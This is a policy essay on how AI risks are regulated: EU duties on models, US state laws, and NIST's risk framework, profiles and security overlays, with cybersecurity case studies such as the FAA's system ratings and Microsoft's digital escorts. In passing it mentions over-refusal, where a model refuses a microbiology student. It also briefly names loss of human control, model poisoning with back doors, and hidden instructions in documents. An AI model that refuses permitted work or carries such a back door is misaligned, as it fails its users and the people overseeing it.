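Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, are exempt from the first two unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through products built on the model, with serious effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. It presumes a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must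 then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

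These are broad instructions, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted under the Commission's supervision, fills them in. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way of complying. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
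- loss of human control over the model
- help with serious cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

None of the four risks is specific to one industry. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they decide in advance what level they will accept, test the model against it, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

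Developers' duties under the Act began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then it has had the power to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

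The EU's rules on uses have been slower to put into practice than its rules on models. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties were due to start a year after the duties on models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a further delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Those standards have to cover many different products, while the model rules apply to a small number of developers. Controls on the model therefore have the practical advantage of being easier to start, though this does not show that they work better.

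### State laws and federal interventions in the US

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the law gives no official the power to approve or block a release.

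New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits matter because a published framework is otherwise the developer's own account of its conduct.

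These laws apply regardless of who uses the model or for what, so they avoid the problem of remits. They may not last if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. They also let developers set many of their own standards, so a company that sets a weak standard and meets it may face less risk of enforcement in California than one that sets a demanding standard and falls short. The EU, by contrast, can order a change to the model whatever the developer has promised.

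The federal government has acted on models too, although the White House told Congress in March 2026 to rely on sector regulators. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

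The episode supports part of the case for model controls. When federal officials thought a risk was urgent, they went to the developer, because no instruction to hospitals or banks would have had the same effect. But it is a poor example of how to set such controls. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), a report in The Information, found that officials would not disclose how the framework worked, so a developer could not easily tell what would satisfy them. The order to Anthropic also affected every customer of the two models. A bank that had built a product on one of them would have had to switch models or stop offering the product, however carefully it had tailored its own controls.

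### Crude thresholds, unforeseen uses and misplaced burdens

Most of these laws decide whom to cover by counting training operations, and critics are right that this is a rough guide to danger. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights in the model, and D the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts it above the EU's line and below California's, though its dangers are the same in Brussels and Sacramento. The count also misses abilities that a small model acquires by learning from a larger one's answers.

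Regulators use the count because a developer can estimate C before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The UK government suggested in 2024 that a threshold should combine training operations with capability tests and change as the technology does. The EU can designate models below its threshold, which serves a similar purpose. A threshold answers much of the objection if officials can raise or lower it, and override it when test results justify doing so. Revenue is harder to defend as a measure of risk. It indicates which companies can afford the paperwork, but a small company can publish a dangerous model, and a revenue threshold will exempt it from the heavier duties.

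Critics also say, correctly, that developers can't foresee every use of a model. But a developer can test whether its model gives useful help with a nerve agent without knowing anything about discharge summaries, and the EU code's four risks are mostly of this sort. Bias is harder to test for. A developer can measure whether a model treats groups differently in general, but only the employer or clinic using it can find out how that affects its own applicants or patients. Nor can any test of the model reveal what is behind a link, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. Developers therefore shouldn't have to answer for every outcome, and sector regulators are still needed, but developers should run the tests they can.

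The remaining objection is that heavy controls prompted by one dangerous use of a model also burden harmless uses, such as a recipe app built on the same model. The financial burden on the app is small, because the developer runs the tests once and spreads the expense over all its customers, and the app's owner has no extra forms to fill in. Other burdens are harder to reduce by sharing them. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may also refuse a microbiology student, and a delayed release holds up everyone who wants to use the model.

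Smith blames regulation for delays of this kind, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no law on the most capable models, so such a law can't explain its 7%. Commercial choices or other rules, such as those on data protection, may explain some of it. If the UK is a fair comparison, the AI Act's duties on models can explain at most part of the four-point difference between the UK and the EU, and the EU's many other digital rules could also explain it.

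## The case for a shared baseline with overlays

Supporters of a shared baseline want to assign each risk control to whoever can carry it out. A hospital, for example, can require a doctor to sign each discharge summary, but only the developer can retrain the model that drafts it. Supporters also want to let each sector, or each kind of use, adjust the common set of controls with an overlay.

The shared baseline might require the developer to test whether the model helps with chemical weapons, and to warn customers before replacing it with a new version. It might also require every deployer to keep logs and name someone responsible for the tool. For the hospital, a health overlay would add the doctor's signature and a check on drug doses. For the bank, a banking overlay would add a check on whether some groups of customers get worse answers. The recipe app would follow only the shared baseline.

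A shared baseline for AI would need some controls that no organisation may drop, namely those whose absence would mainly hurt people outside the organisation that dropped them. Federal security baselines have few mandatory controls of this kind, though the White House budget office can bar agencies from removing particular ones.

### Profiles for a use and profiles for a technology

NIST has built much of what such a system needs, but not the locked core. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (find the risks in their context), measure (test and track them) and manage (act on them). NIST (2023) intended the framework to be voluntary and "non-sector-specific", so organisations have to turn it into profiles before they can learn much from it about their own case.

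NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) defines a use-case profile as the framework applied to a particular setting, such as hiring or fair housing, based on the user's legal duties, resources and risk tolerance. A cross-sectoral profile covers the risks of models or activities common to many sectors, such as the use of large language models or cloud services. A bank might need a lending profile to check whether its model treats applicants lawfully and a cross-sectoral profile to check whether the model makes things up, a problem that matters just as much to a hospital.

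The framework prescribes no template for profiles, which makes them easy to write but harder to combine. One group may organize its profile by the four functions and another, like the Treasury's partners, by stage of adoption.

Profiles can also cover a group of sectors. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) proposed a single NIST profile for all critical infrastructure, which includes power, water and hospitals. These sectors have different regulators but similar needs: equipment that fails safely, systems that keep working in a degraded state, and AI that works with decades-old machinery. The profile would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require. An overlay for these shared needs could save several regulators from drafting the same controls separately.

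### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published its first cross-sectoral profile, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), in July 2024 as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It covers models that produce text, images, audio or video, and lists twelve categories of risk.

| Risk category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
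| Confabulation | False content that the model presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | The heavy computing that training and running models require |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
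| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or treating it as human |
| Information integrity | Disinformation, and content that blurs fact and fiction |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected work or exposing trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
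| Value chain and component integration | Data and parts from other suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace |

Hardly any of these risks belong to one industry, which is the argument for handling them together. But putting a risk on a shared list doesn't settle who should deal with it. NIST notes that a risk can arise in the model, in a particular use, or across a whole ecosystem of users, and that the remedies may differ. Its example of confabulation is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The developer can make such errors rarer, and the hospital can make doctors more likely to notice them. The profile's users have to work out how to divide these responsibilities themselves.

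About 35 pages of suggested actions follow the list. Most of the actions concern the four subjects NIST's working group took up: governance, tracing where content came from, testing before deployment, and disclosing incidents. NIST confined the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. It cited research in which language models gave minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine provides. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so an organisation can't rely on it now that models are far more capable.

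In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order commissioning the profile. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the profile as current guidance, with a notice that NIST was revising the framework the profile is based on.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

The twelve categories are broad, and a security engineer needs something closer to a checklist. In August 2025 NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a set of overlays that would adapt its security catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI. It proposed five use cases:

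- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a tool that screens job applications
- using a single AI agent, a system that takes actions with limited human supervision
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains the method to prospective users. NIST picks a use case, assesses its security risks, selects and tailors controls for them, and then looks for gaps between those controls and what an organisation already does. One example is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to make it misbehave or plant a hidden back door. Many existing controls, such as access limits and supplier checks, help against this. The gap analysis matters because an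 organisation may apply those controls to its office computers but not to the model's files. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect most of the controls for AI to resemble those for any other software.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Outside government, superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the overlays do not focus on such systems. They cover the same five use cases as before, including one that applies to software that sorts CVs.

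Progress has been slower than NIST planned. It first hoped to issue a draft overlay in late 2025. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, and set a new target of June for full drafts of that overlay and of a general volume on method. In the outline, it also promised a final version of the whole series in 2027, if resources allow. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, the concept paper and the outline were still the only documents there, so an organisation that wants to secure a chatbot or an agent does not yet have an overlay from the project to apply.

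### How the outline changes three controls

The sample is detailed enough to show what an overlay would do. In the outline, NIST (2026) uses two examples of predictive AI. One predicts when machinery will need repair, and the other scans CVs to predict which candidates will succeed. NIST assumes that a company running the second system has already rated it as moderate-impact and put the moderate baseline in place.

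That baseline includes AC-6, least privilege, under which people get only the access their work requires. The overlay keeps the requirement unchanged and adds advice on applying it to software. The company should consider giving separate identities to the process that trains the model, the service that runs it and the tools that monitor it, and should restrict each to particular data and files. That way, an intruder who takes over the monitoring tool can't rewrite the training data.

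The baseline also includes RA-5, on scanning for vulnerabilities, but leaves blank how often to scan. The overlay specifies scans when the company deploys the system, after any significant change to the model or the process that feeds it, and at intervals the company chooses according to risk. Ordinary software schedules can miss these changes to the model or the process that feeds it.

SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, is not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay adds it. Exfiltration normally means smuggling files out of a network, but an attacker may also be able to extract parts of a model's training data just by sending the model well-chosen inputs and studying the results. The company would have to guard against that too, and test for it more often if the data are sensitive.

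The outline treats eleven controls in this much detail, five already in the moderate baseline and six added to it. NIST fills in a blank in the requirement for only one, RA-5, and rewrites none of the requirements. It adds text to the discussion section of all eleven, but in NIST's catalogue that section offers guidance and imposes no requirements. An auditor might therefore pass two companies on AC-6 even though only one gave its training process a separate identity. The finished overlay may be stricter, since NIST names nearly fifty more candidate controls, including penetration testing, which the federal baselines require only for high-impact systems.

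### What the overlays leave out

NIST limits the overlays to protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they have the same gap as its security ratings. A CV-screening model that no one has tampered with can still reject good candidates because of their sex or age. Under CM-4, one of the controls in the outline, the company should analyse whether a change to the system could introduce bias or make the results less accurate before making it. But a model that was biased from the start and never changes would not trigger that analysis.

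NIST's overlays are also organized by type of AI system, not by sector. A hospital's drafting tool and a bank's complaints tool would both come under the overlay for generative AI, while a bank's tool for predicting loan defaults would come under a different one. This makes sense for security, because an attack on a language model works in much the same way wherever the model is used. But it also means that health and banking bodies would still have to write the sector overlays that the middle position requires, on top of NIST's.

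The overlay can also leave gaps in a small organisation's security. It can include an enhancement such as SC-7(10) without SC-7, the basic control it extends, because NIST assumes the organisation already has SC-7 in place. A clinic that never adopted a federal baseline and applied only the overlay would protect its model against subtle attacks but might lack an ordinary firewall.

### A baseline written for developers

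NIST plans its overlay for developers as the fourth of five volumes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have already written a broader baseline for developers, the AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems and Foundation Models. Its contributors include Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Dan Hendrycks. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes Version 1.1 as the profile's first annual update.

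The Berkeley profile keeps the four functions of NIST's framework but prioritizes some steps for every developer of general-purpose models. Under the profile, developers should decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, identify foreseeable misuse, and have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities. They should also consider whether failures could occur in many high-stakes settings at once, and keep track of risks they can't yet measure. They should revisit all of this whenever they decide whether to continue training a model or release it. The profile covers much that NIST's overlays omit, because security is only one part of it.

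It also has a rule for dividing the work, which the Generative AI Profile lacks. An organisation should take on a task if it has the information and ability to do it, particularly if it is much better placed than others in the chain. The chemical-weapons test then falls to the developer and the doctor's signature to the hospital. The rule helps less with shared problems, such as hidden instructions in documents, where the developer can train the model to resist them and the hospital can control which documents the model reads. Each could decide in good faith that the other was better placed, which a baseline would prevent if it specified who was responsible for the task.

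In February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate profile for AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the centre reasoned that controls designed around a model don't adequately address systems that make decisions and set sub-goals on their own. The two documents resemble a baseline with an overlay, organised by kind of system, as NIST's are.

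### When two overlays conflict

Suppose the hospital builds an agent that reads patients' records and books follow-up appointments. NIST's planned overlays for generative AI and for agents would both cover it, and a health overlay might too. NIST expects organisations to use its overlays "collectively", but the outline has no rule for cases where they conflict.

Many conflicts between overlays are easy to resolve. If one overlay requires a scan every 90 days and another requires one every 30, the hospital can scan every 30 days and satisfy both. If one overlay removes a control that another requires, the hospital can keep it. A simple rule would be to apply every control that any overlay requires, at the strictest setting. Each additional overlay would raise the cost, but the rule is at least clear.

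The rule fails when two overlays protect different things. A health overlay might require the hospital to keep the agent's logs for six years so that investigators can reconstruct a mistake, while a privacy overlay requires it to delete personal details after 30 days. Neither requirement is stricter than the other. The hospital could remove names from the logs after 30 days, but then an investigator might not be able to match an error to a patient. Somebody has to decide which purpose matters more, and within one hospital a senior official can do that, as the authorising official does for a national security system.

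Conflicts over the model itself are harder to settle. Doctors need plain answers about lethal doses of medicines, so a health overlay might require the model to give them. An overlay for services that teenagers use might require it to refuse. The developer can often satisfy both by giving each product its own instructions and filters. But if the second overlay requires training the refusal into the weights, the developer has to maintain two versions of the model or break one of the rules, and no official has authority over both the hospital and the teenagers' app.

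NIST runs a public repository where communities can share overlays for its security catalogue, but it doesn't settle conflicts between them. The terms make users solely responsible for deciding whether an overlay is appropriate, and NIST offers no warranty. NIST is also adding layers of its own, including another profile, on AI and cybersecurity, which it released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, according to National Law Review. A shared baseline for AI would need a body with the power to settle conflicts that affect the model and to reject any overlay that weakens the locked core.

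### Keeping the shared part current

Whoever maintains the baseline has great influence over everyone who relies on it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction did not mention the Generative AI Profile, but three of the profile's twelve categories (information integrity, environmental impacts, and harmful bias) cover closely related subjects. If NIST made the same change to the profile, each sector that still cared about those risks would have to add them back itself.

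Businesses have objected to a possible large rewrite of the framework. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 ten industry groups, including the American Bankers Association and associations for carmakers and software companies, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter to keep it. Their members had spent time and money adopting the framework, and lobbyists feared that a broad revision would prompt states to write their own versions. The letter is decent evidence that companies value a common starting point, at least when the alternative is a different one in each state.

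Technical change also causes trouble. NIST links each control in the January outline to numbered entries in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft new edition of the taxonomy that concentrates on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST may therefore have to recheck those links before it has issued a single draft overlay.

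Sectors that had built on the old version would have to do the same checking, and developers release new models every few months. One way to limit the work is to lock only duties that change slowly, such as testing whether models can help people make weapons and reporting serious incidents, and to keep the test methods in a separate document that experts can revise quickly. Annual updates like the Berkeley team's would suit that document better than the pace of the framework, which is still at version 1.0 almost four years after its release.

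### Whether a voluntary baseline binds anyone

Organisations don't have to use NIST's AI overlays. NIST tells them they can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. A federal agency must still start from the ordinary security baseline for its AI system, but it can ignore everything the overlay adds about AI. Companies don't have to use either the baseline or the overlays.

Voluntary guidance can become compulsory through contracts. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when writing that framework, because the Pentagon has often made contractors follow NIST's cybersecurity standards. If a developer changed its model to win such a contract, every other customer using the same weights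 would benefit. Bank examiners may put similar pressure on suppliers through the Treasury's framework. But a developer that publishes its weights and sells to neither the Pentagon nor a bank would not face this pressure.

Relying on voluntary adoption is a serious weakness for the controls that matter most to the design. A company may well adopt a voluntary security overlay, because it already wants to protect its data and keep its service running. It has much less reason to pay for testing a model for weapons risks, or to delay a release because of the result, when most of the benefit goes to other people. The Berkeley researchers draw a similar conclusion about their own work, arguing in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* that standards for these models should be mandatory for developers and that regulators need the authority and resources to enforce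 them. The EU has gone furthest in that direction, with binding duties on models beneath its separate duties on high-risk uses.

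## Do controls survive tailoring? The record in US government cybersecurity

Sector profiles and shared baselines both depend on organisations keeping the controls they need when they adapt a common list. US agencies and their contractors have been adapting such lists for about two decades, and auditors and reporters have examined some of the results. In the best-documented cases, controls were missing or inadequate because everyone assumed they were already in place, because an agency rated its systems too low and so started from too short a list, or because a supplier used a weaker substitute.

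### Controls that everyone assumed were in place

A company that makes parts for a fighter aircraft may hold drawings that the government wants to protect even though they are not secret. Such material is called controlled unclassified information. The company's computers are not federal systems, so the federal baselines do not apply to them directly. NIST tailored the moderate baseline once for all such companies, producing a shorter list, SP 800-171.

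NIST turned controls in that baseline into requirements if they protected the confidentiality of the information. It left out controls that mainly served another purpose, such as keeping a service running, and controls that only the government could carry out. It also left out controls labelled NFO, for "nonfederal organization", because it expected any company to satisfy them routinely.

Revision 2 of the document, from 2020, puts about 60 controls in the NFO group. They include written policies and procedures for almost every family of controls, rules of behaviour for users, agreements on exchanging information with other organisations' systems, and oversight of outside service providers. A company's other safeguards depend on many of these. For example, a company can restrict access to the drawings, but the restriction may not last if nobody has written down who can grant access and who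 reviews the access list.

The expectation was reasonable for a large, well-run contractor, but nothing prompted anyone to check whether it was met. A company without a written policy broke none of the listed requirements, and assessors had no separate item on policies to mark as missing. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) reports feedback that certain NFO controls, including the basic policy control in each family, "were not being implemented or assessed". NIST abolished the category in Revision 3, released in May 2024.

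NIST then turned some of the NFO controls into requirements. A single requirement on policies and procedures now replaces the separate policy controls, and others cover rules of behaviour, information exchange and outside services. NIST moved the rest into the groups of controls it leaves out, either because they do little for confidentiality or because they are the government's responsibility. So NIST decided it could no longer rely on contractors to implement the 60 controls out of habit, but it did not conclude that contractors needed every one.

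Revision 3 adds a group for controls that NIST leaves out because a related control already gives the same protection. As with the NFO group, the reason for omitting these controls is that the protection should exist anyway. But NIST can now point to another control in the catalogue that provides it, whereas the NFO group relied on a belief about how companies behave. NIST also published an overlay that shows its decision on every control in the moderate baseline, including each control's individual parts.

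Revision 3 also dealt with requirements that had stayed on the list but become much weaker. NIST had written them in general terms, and assessors disagreed about whether a company had met them. The new versions are more specific, with blanks for details such as how often to do something. The federal agency can fill in these blanks, and the contractor must fill in any that remain.

Defence contractors, the largest group of users, did not move to NIST's new list when it came out, even though it corrected a known gap. Their standard contract clause would have tied new contracts to whichever revision was current, but on 2 May 2024, shortly before Revision 3 appeared, the Defense Department told its contracting officers to keep using Revision 2. The department's certification programme, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, also tests companies against the 110 requirements of Revision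 2. The department had a practical reason to keep Revision 2, since contractors had spent years preparing for it.

NIST's evidence came from comments by people who used the document. NIST gave no figure for how many contractors lacked the controls and did not connect the gap to any breach. Still, it had made the assumption itself and had seven years of experience with it, so its decision to withdraw the assumption deserves a good deal of weight.

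Controls that an organisation inherits from someone else can go missing in much the same way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, relies on cloud companies for two systems that serve drone operators. DOT OIG, the inspector general's office at the Transportation Department, recommended that the owners of those systems check which controls were the cloud provider's responsibility and which were the FAA's. It also recommended that they confirm with the providers of common controls that those controls were in place, and review each provider's list of unfixed weaknesses every month. An owner who skips these steps can list a control as "inherited" in a security plan without knowing whether it exists.

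### Air traffic systems that started from too low a rating

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization directs aircraft in more than 17% of the world's airspace. A failure in its computers could kill people, which is enough for a high rating under NIST's standard. But DOT OIG (2021) reported that the FAA had for years rated all of the organisation's systems low or moderate, including many that provide safety-critical services.

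A wrong rating is harder to notice than a wrong removal. An agency that removes penetration testing from the high baseline has to justify the removal. If it wrongly rates the system as moderate instead, it doesn't have to explain the omission, because the moderate baseline doesn't include penetration testing. A reviewer who compared the plan with that baseline might find nothing wrong.

The FAA began to correct the ratings in August 2017, when it told managers that it was raising 61 systems to high. In January 2018, many of the people responsible for the systems appealed to a board that the FAA had convened, and 50 of the 61 systems were rated high when the appeals ended, according to DOT OIG's *Audit Initiated of FAA’s System Security Re-Categorizations*. By August 2021, the number had fallen to 45.

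Some owners who appealed may have been right, since an agency can overrate a system too. But an owner who wins an appeal also avoids the expense of the extra controls, so the people who know a system best have a reason to play down the harm it could do. Passengers, who would suffer most from a rating that was too low, had no part in the process.

The 2021 audit made six recommendations, including steps to reduce the risk until the re-rated systems had their new controls, and the FAA accepted all of them. Few details are public because the department treated the findings as sensitive, and HSToday, a homeland security news site, noted that much of the report was blacked out. The inspector general disclosed that the FAA was not holding system owners responsible for fixing the gaps. DOT OIG's entry in a government database of audits lists two of the six recommendations as open, with their text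 withheld.

In a follow-up audit, the inspector general's staff reviewed the records of all 45 systems and interviewed officials between October 2024 and January 2026, as FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* describes. They reported on 1 April 2026 that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 controls that the systems required, or 11.3%. On average, each system required 361 controls, of which about 41 were missing or incomplete.

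The true figure may be higher, because the auditors took it from the FAA's own documentation, which they found unreliable. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that 38 of the 45 systems lacked up-to-date records for the controls in the high baseline. The records omitted some controls and marked others as implemented when they did not meet the requirement. Fifteen systems still had controls chosen from an edition of NIST's catalogue that NIST replaced in 2020. The new edition added a family of controls on supply chain risk.

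The FAA also kept its list of known weaknesses in its own tool, and staff copied entries by hand into the department's official system. Entries arrived late or not at all. Every system for automation, communication, navigation and weather had unreported weaknesses, as did 14 of the 17 surveillance systems. The inspector general warned that the FAA and the department might fail to see threats common to several systems. Even good records for each system would not have revealed those threats unless somebody could read them together.

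In its defence, the FAA cited limited funds, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. It said many systems would need major changes or replacement before they could meet the high baseline. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research institute, argues in *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026) that this explanation cannot account for systems that were still following an outdated standard.

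Both have a point, because updating a security plan takes staff time rather than new equipment, but some of the existing equipment is hard to secure. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in 2024 that the FAA had judged 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially so. The owner of one of these systems may know which control is missing but be unable to install it until the system is replaced.

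The FAA could have written down what each missing control meant for safety. The first of the auditors' four recommendations is that it now do so, by identifying every control in the high baseline that it has not selected and implemented, analysing the consequences of each omission, and setting dates for fixing them. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA’s security controls for high-impact systems* lists the recommendations. The FAA promised to carry out all four by 31 December 2026. That would be more than nine years after it told managers that the ratings were too low.

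Like the FAA's ratings, those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have raised doubts. The EPA's inspector general examined emergency response systems and recommended that the agency involve the people who depend on a system when rating it, include every type of information the system holds, and document the decision. These are ordinary steps in NIST's method. Overlooking even one type of information can lower a rating directly, because under the high water mark that type alone may have made the system high-impact.

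### Digital escorts in place of a citizenship rule

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft wanted to sell the department cloud services, but it maintained its products with engineers in India, China, Europe and elsewhere. Its solution was the "digital escort", which Microsoft had used for nearly a decade when the investigative newsroom ProPublica brought it to public attention in July 2025.

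When something needed fixing, an engineer abroad opened a request. A US-based escort with a security clearance took the request, and the two met on a conference call. The engineer then sent commands to the escort, who entered them into the government's system. Microsoft could therefore say that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems.

The idea of digital escorts came from NIST, which already recommended escorts for maintenance workers without clearance in restricted government offices. But NIST said an escort should be "technically qualified" as well as cleared, and many of the digital escorts were not technically qualified. One of Microsoft's contractors advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a bonus. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers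 in China. The contractor said it tested applicants' technical ability and trained the people it hired.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that if an engineer sent a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". He said an escort mainly stopped engineers from seeing passwords or customer data, and provided a recording and a witness.

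The citizenship rule is meant instead to deny system access to people whom a foreign government could pressure, and Chinese law gives officials wide powers to demand data. An escort who watches the screen is a fair replacement for the rule in guarding against snooping or accidents, but an escort who can't read the commands does little about sabotage beyond leaving a record for investigators.

Microsoft had other safeguards, including activity logs, automated code checks and an internal review of requests called Lockbox. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the arrangement said these left minimal risk. They may have helped a good deal, but the company declined to explain how Lockbox works, so outsiders have little information for judging the safeguards. ProPublica wrote that it was difficult to know whether any engineer had used the arrangement for an attack.

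Cost was a major factor in the choice. Defense officials had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, said that doing this widely would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. Unreasonable cost is a valid reason for using a compensating control, but the agency must still accept the remaining risk, and it can do that only if it knows what the substitute is.

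Microsoft says that it told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025, which covers escorts about two-thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote that screened operators escort "non-screened personnel" who request access. It did not mention that those personnel included foreigners, that some were in China, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. The department's technology agency reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said that he hadn't known about the escorts, and blamed a failure to ask the supplier the perfect question.

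Cloud suppliers to the government must hire an accredited outside firm to check their controls, and Microsoft hired Kratos. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos vehemently denied this and pointed to its accreditation. It said its work determines whether suppliers have documented their controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had. Even an honest assessor would have had trouble catching the problem if its job was only to confirm that the controls matched their description in the plan.

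Warnings from insiders also led to little action. Tom Schiller, a former contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. The technology agency's inspector general interviewed him, referred the matter to management and closed the case. The board that investigated the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's hosted email did not mention escorts in its published report.

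Publicity worked much faster, and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems the same month. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, a new outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had planted anything in the code. According to ProPublica, he said the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

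In September the department changed the rules. Suppliers may use only personnel from countries that it does not regard as adversaries, escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must identify the escort, the foreign worker, the worker's country and the commands they ran, according to ProPublica. That December, Congress passed a law banning anyone based in China or another adversarial country from the department's IT work (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). The department thus kept escorts as a substitute control for engineers from other countries, but restored the requirement that escorts be technically qualified, which had been in NIST's guidance from the start.

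### Bad tailoring and unfinished work

Not all of this is evidence against tailoring. Most of the FAA's 1,836 gaps involve controls that the agency accepted as applicable but had not finished implementing. An agency forbidden to tailor could have had the same gaps. The FAA's original ratings were a mistake in choosing the baseline, which comes before tailoring, though they affected the list of controls as much as any removal. The NFO group and the digital escorts are closer to tailoring failures, because NIST removed controls from a baseline and Microsoft replaced one with a substitute.

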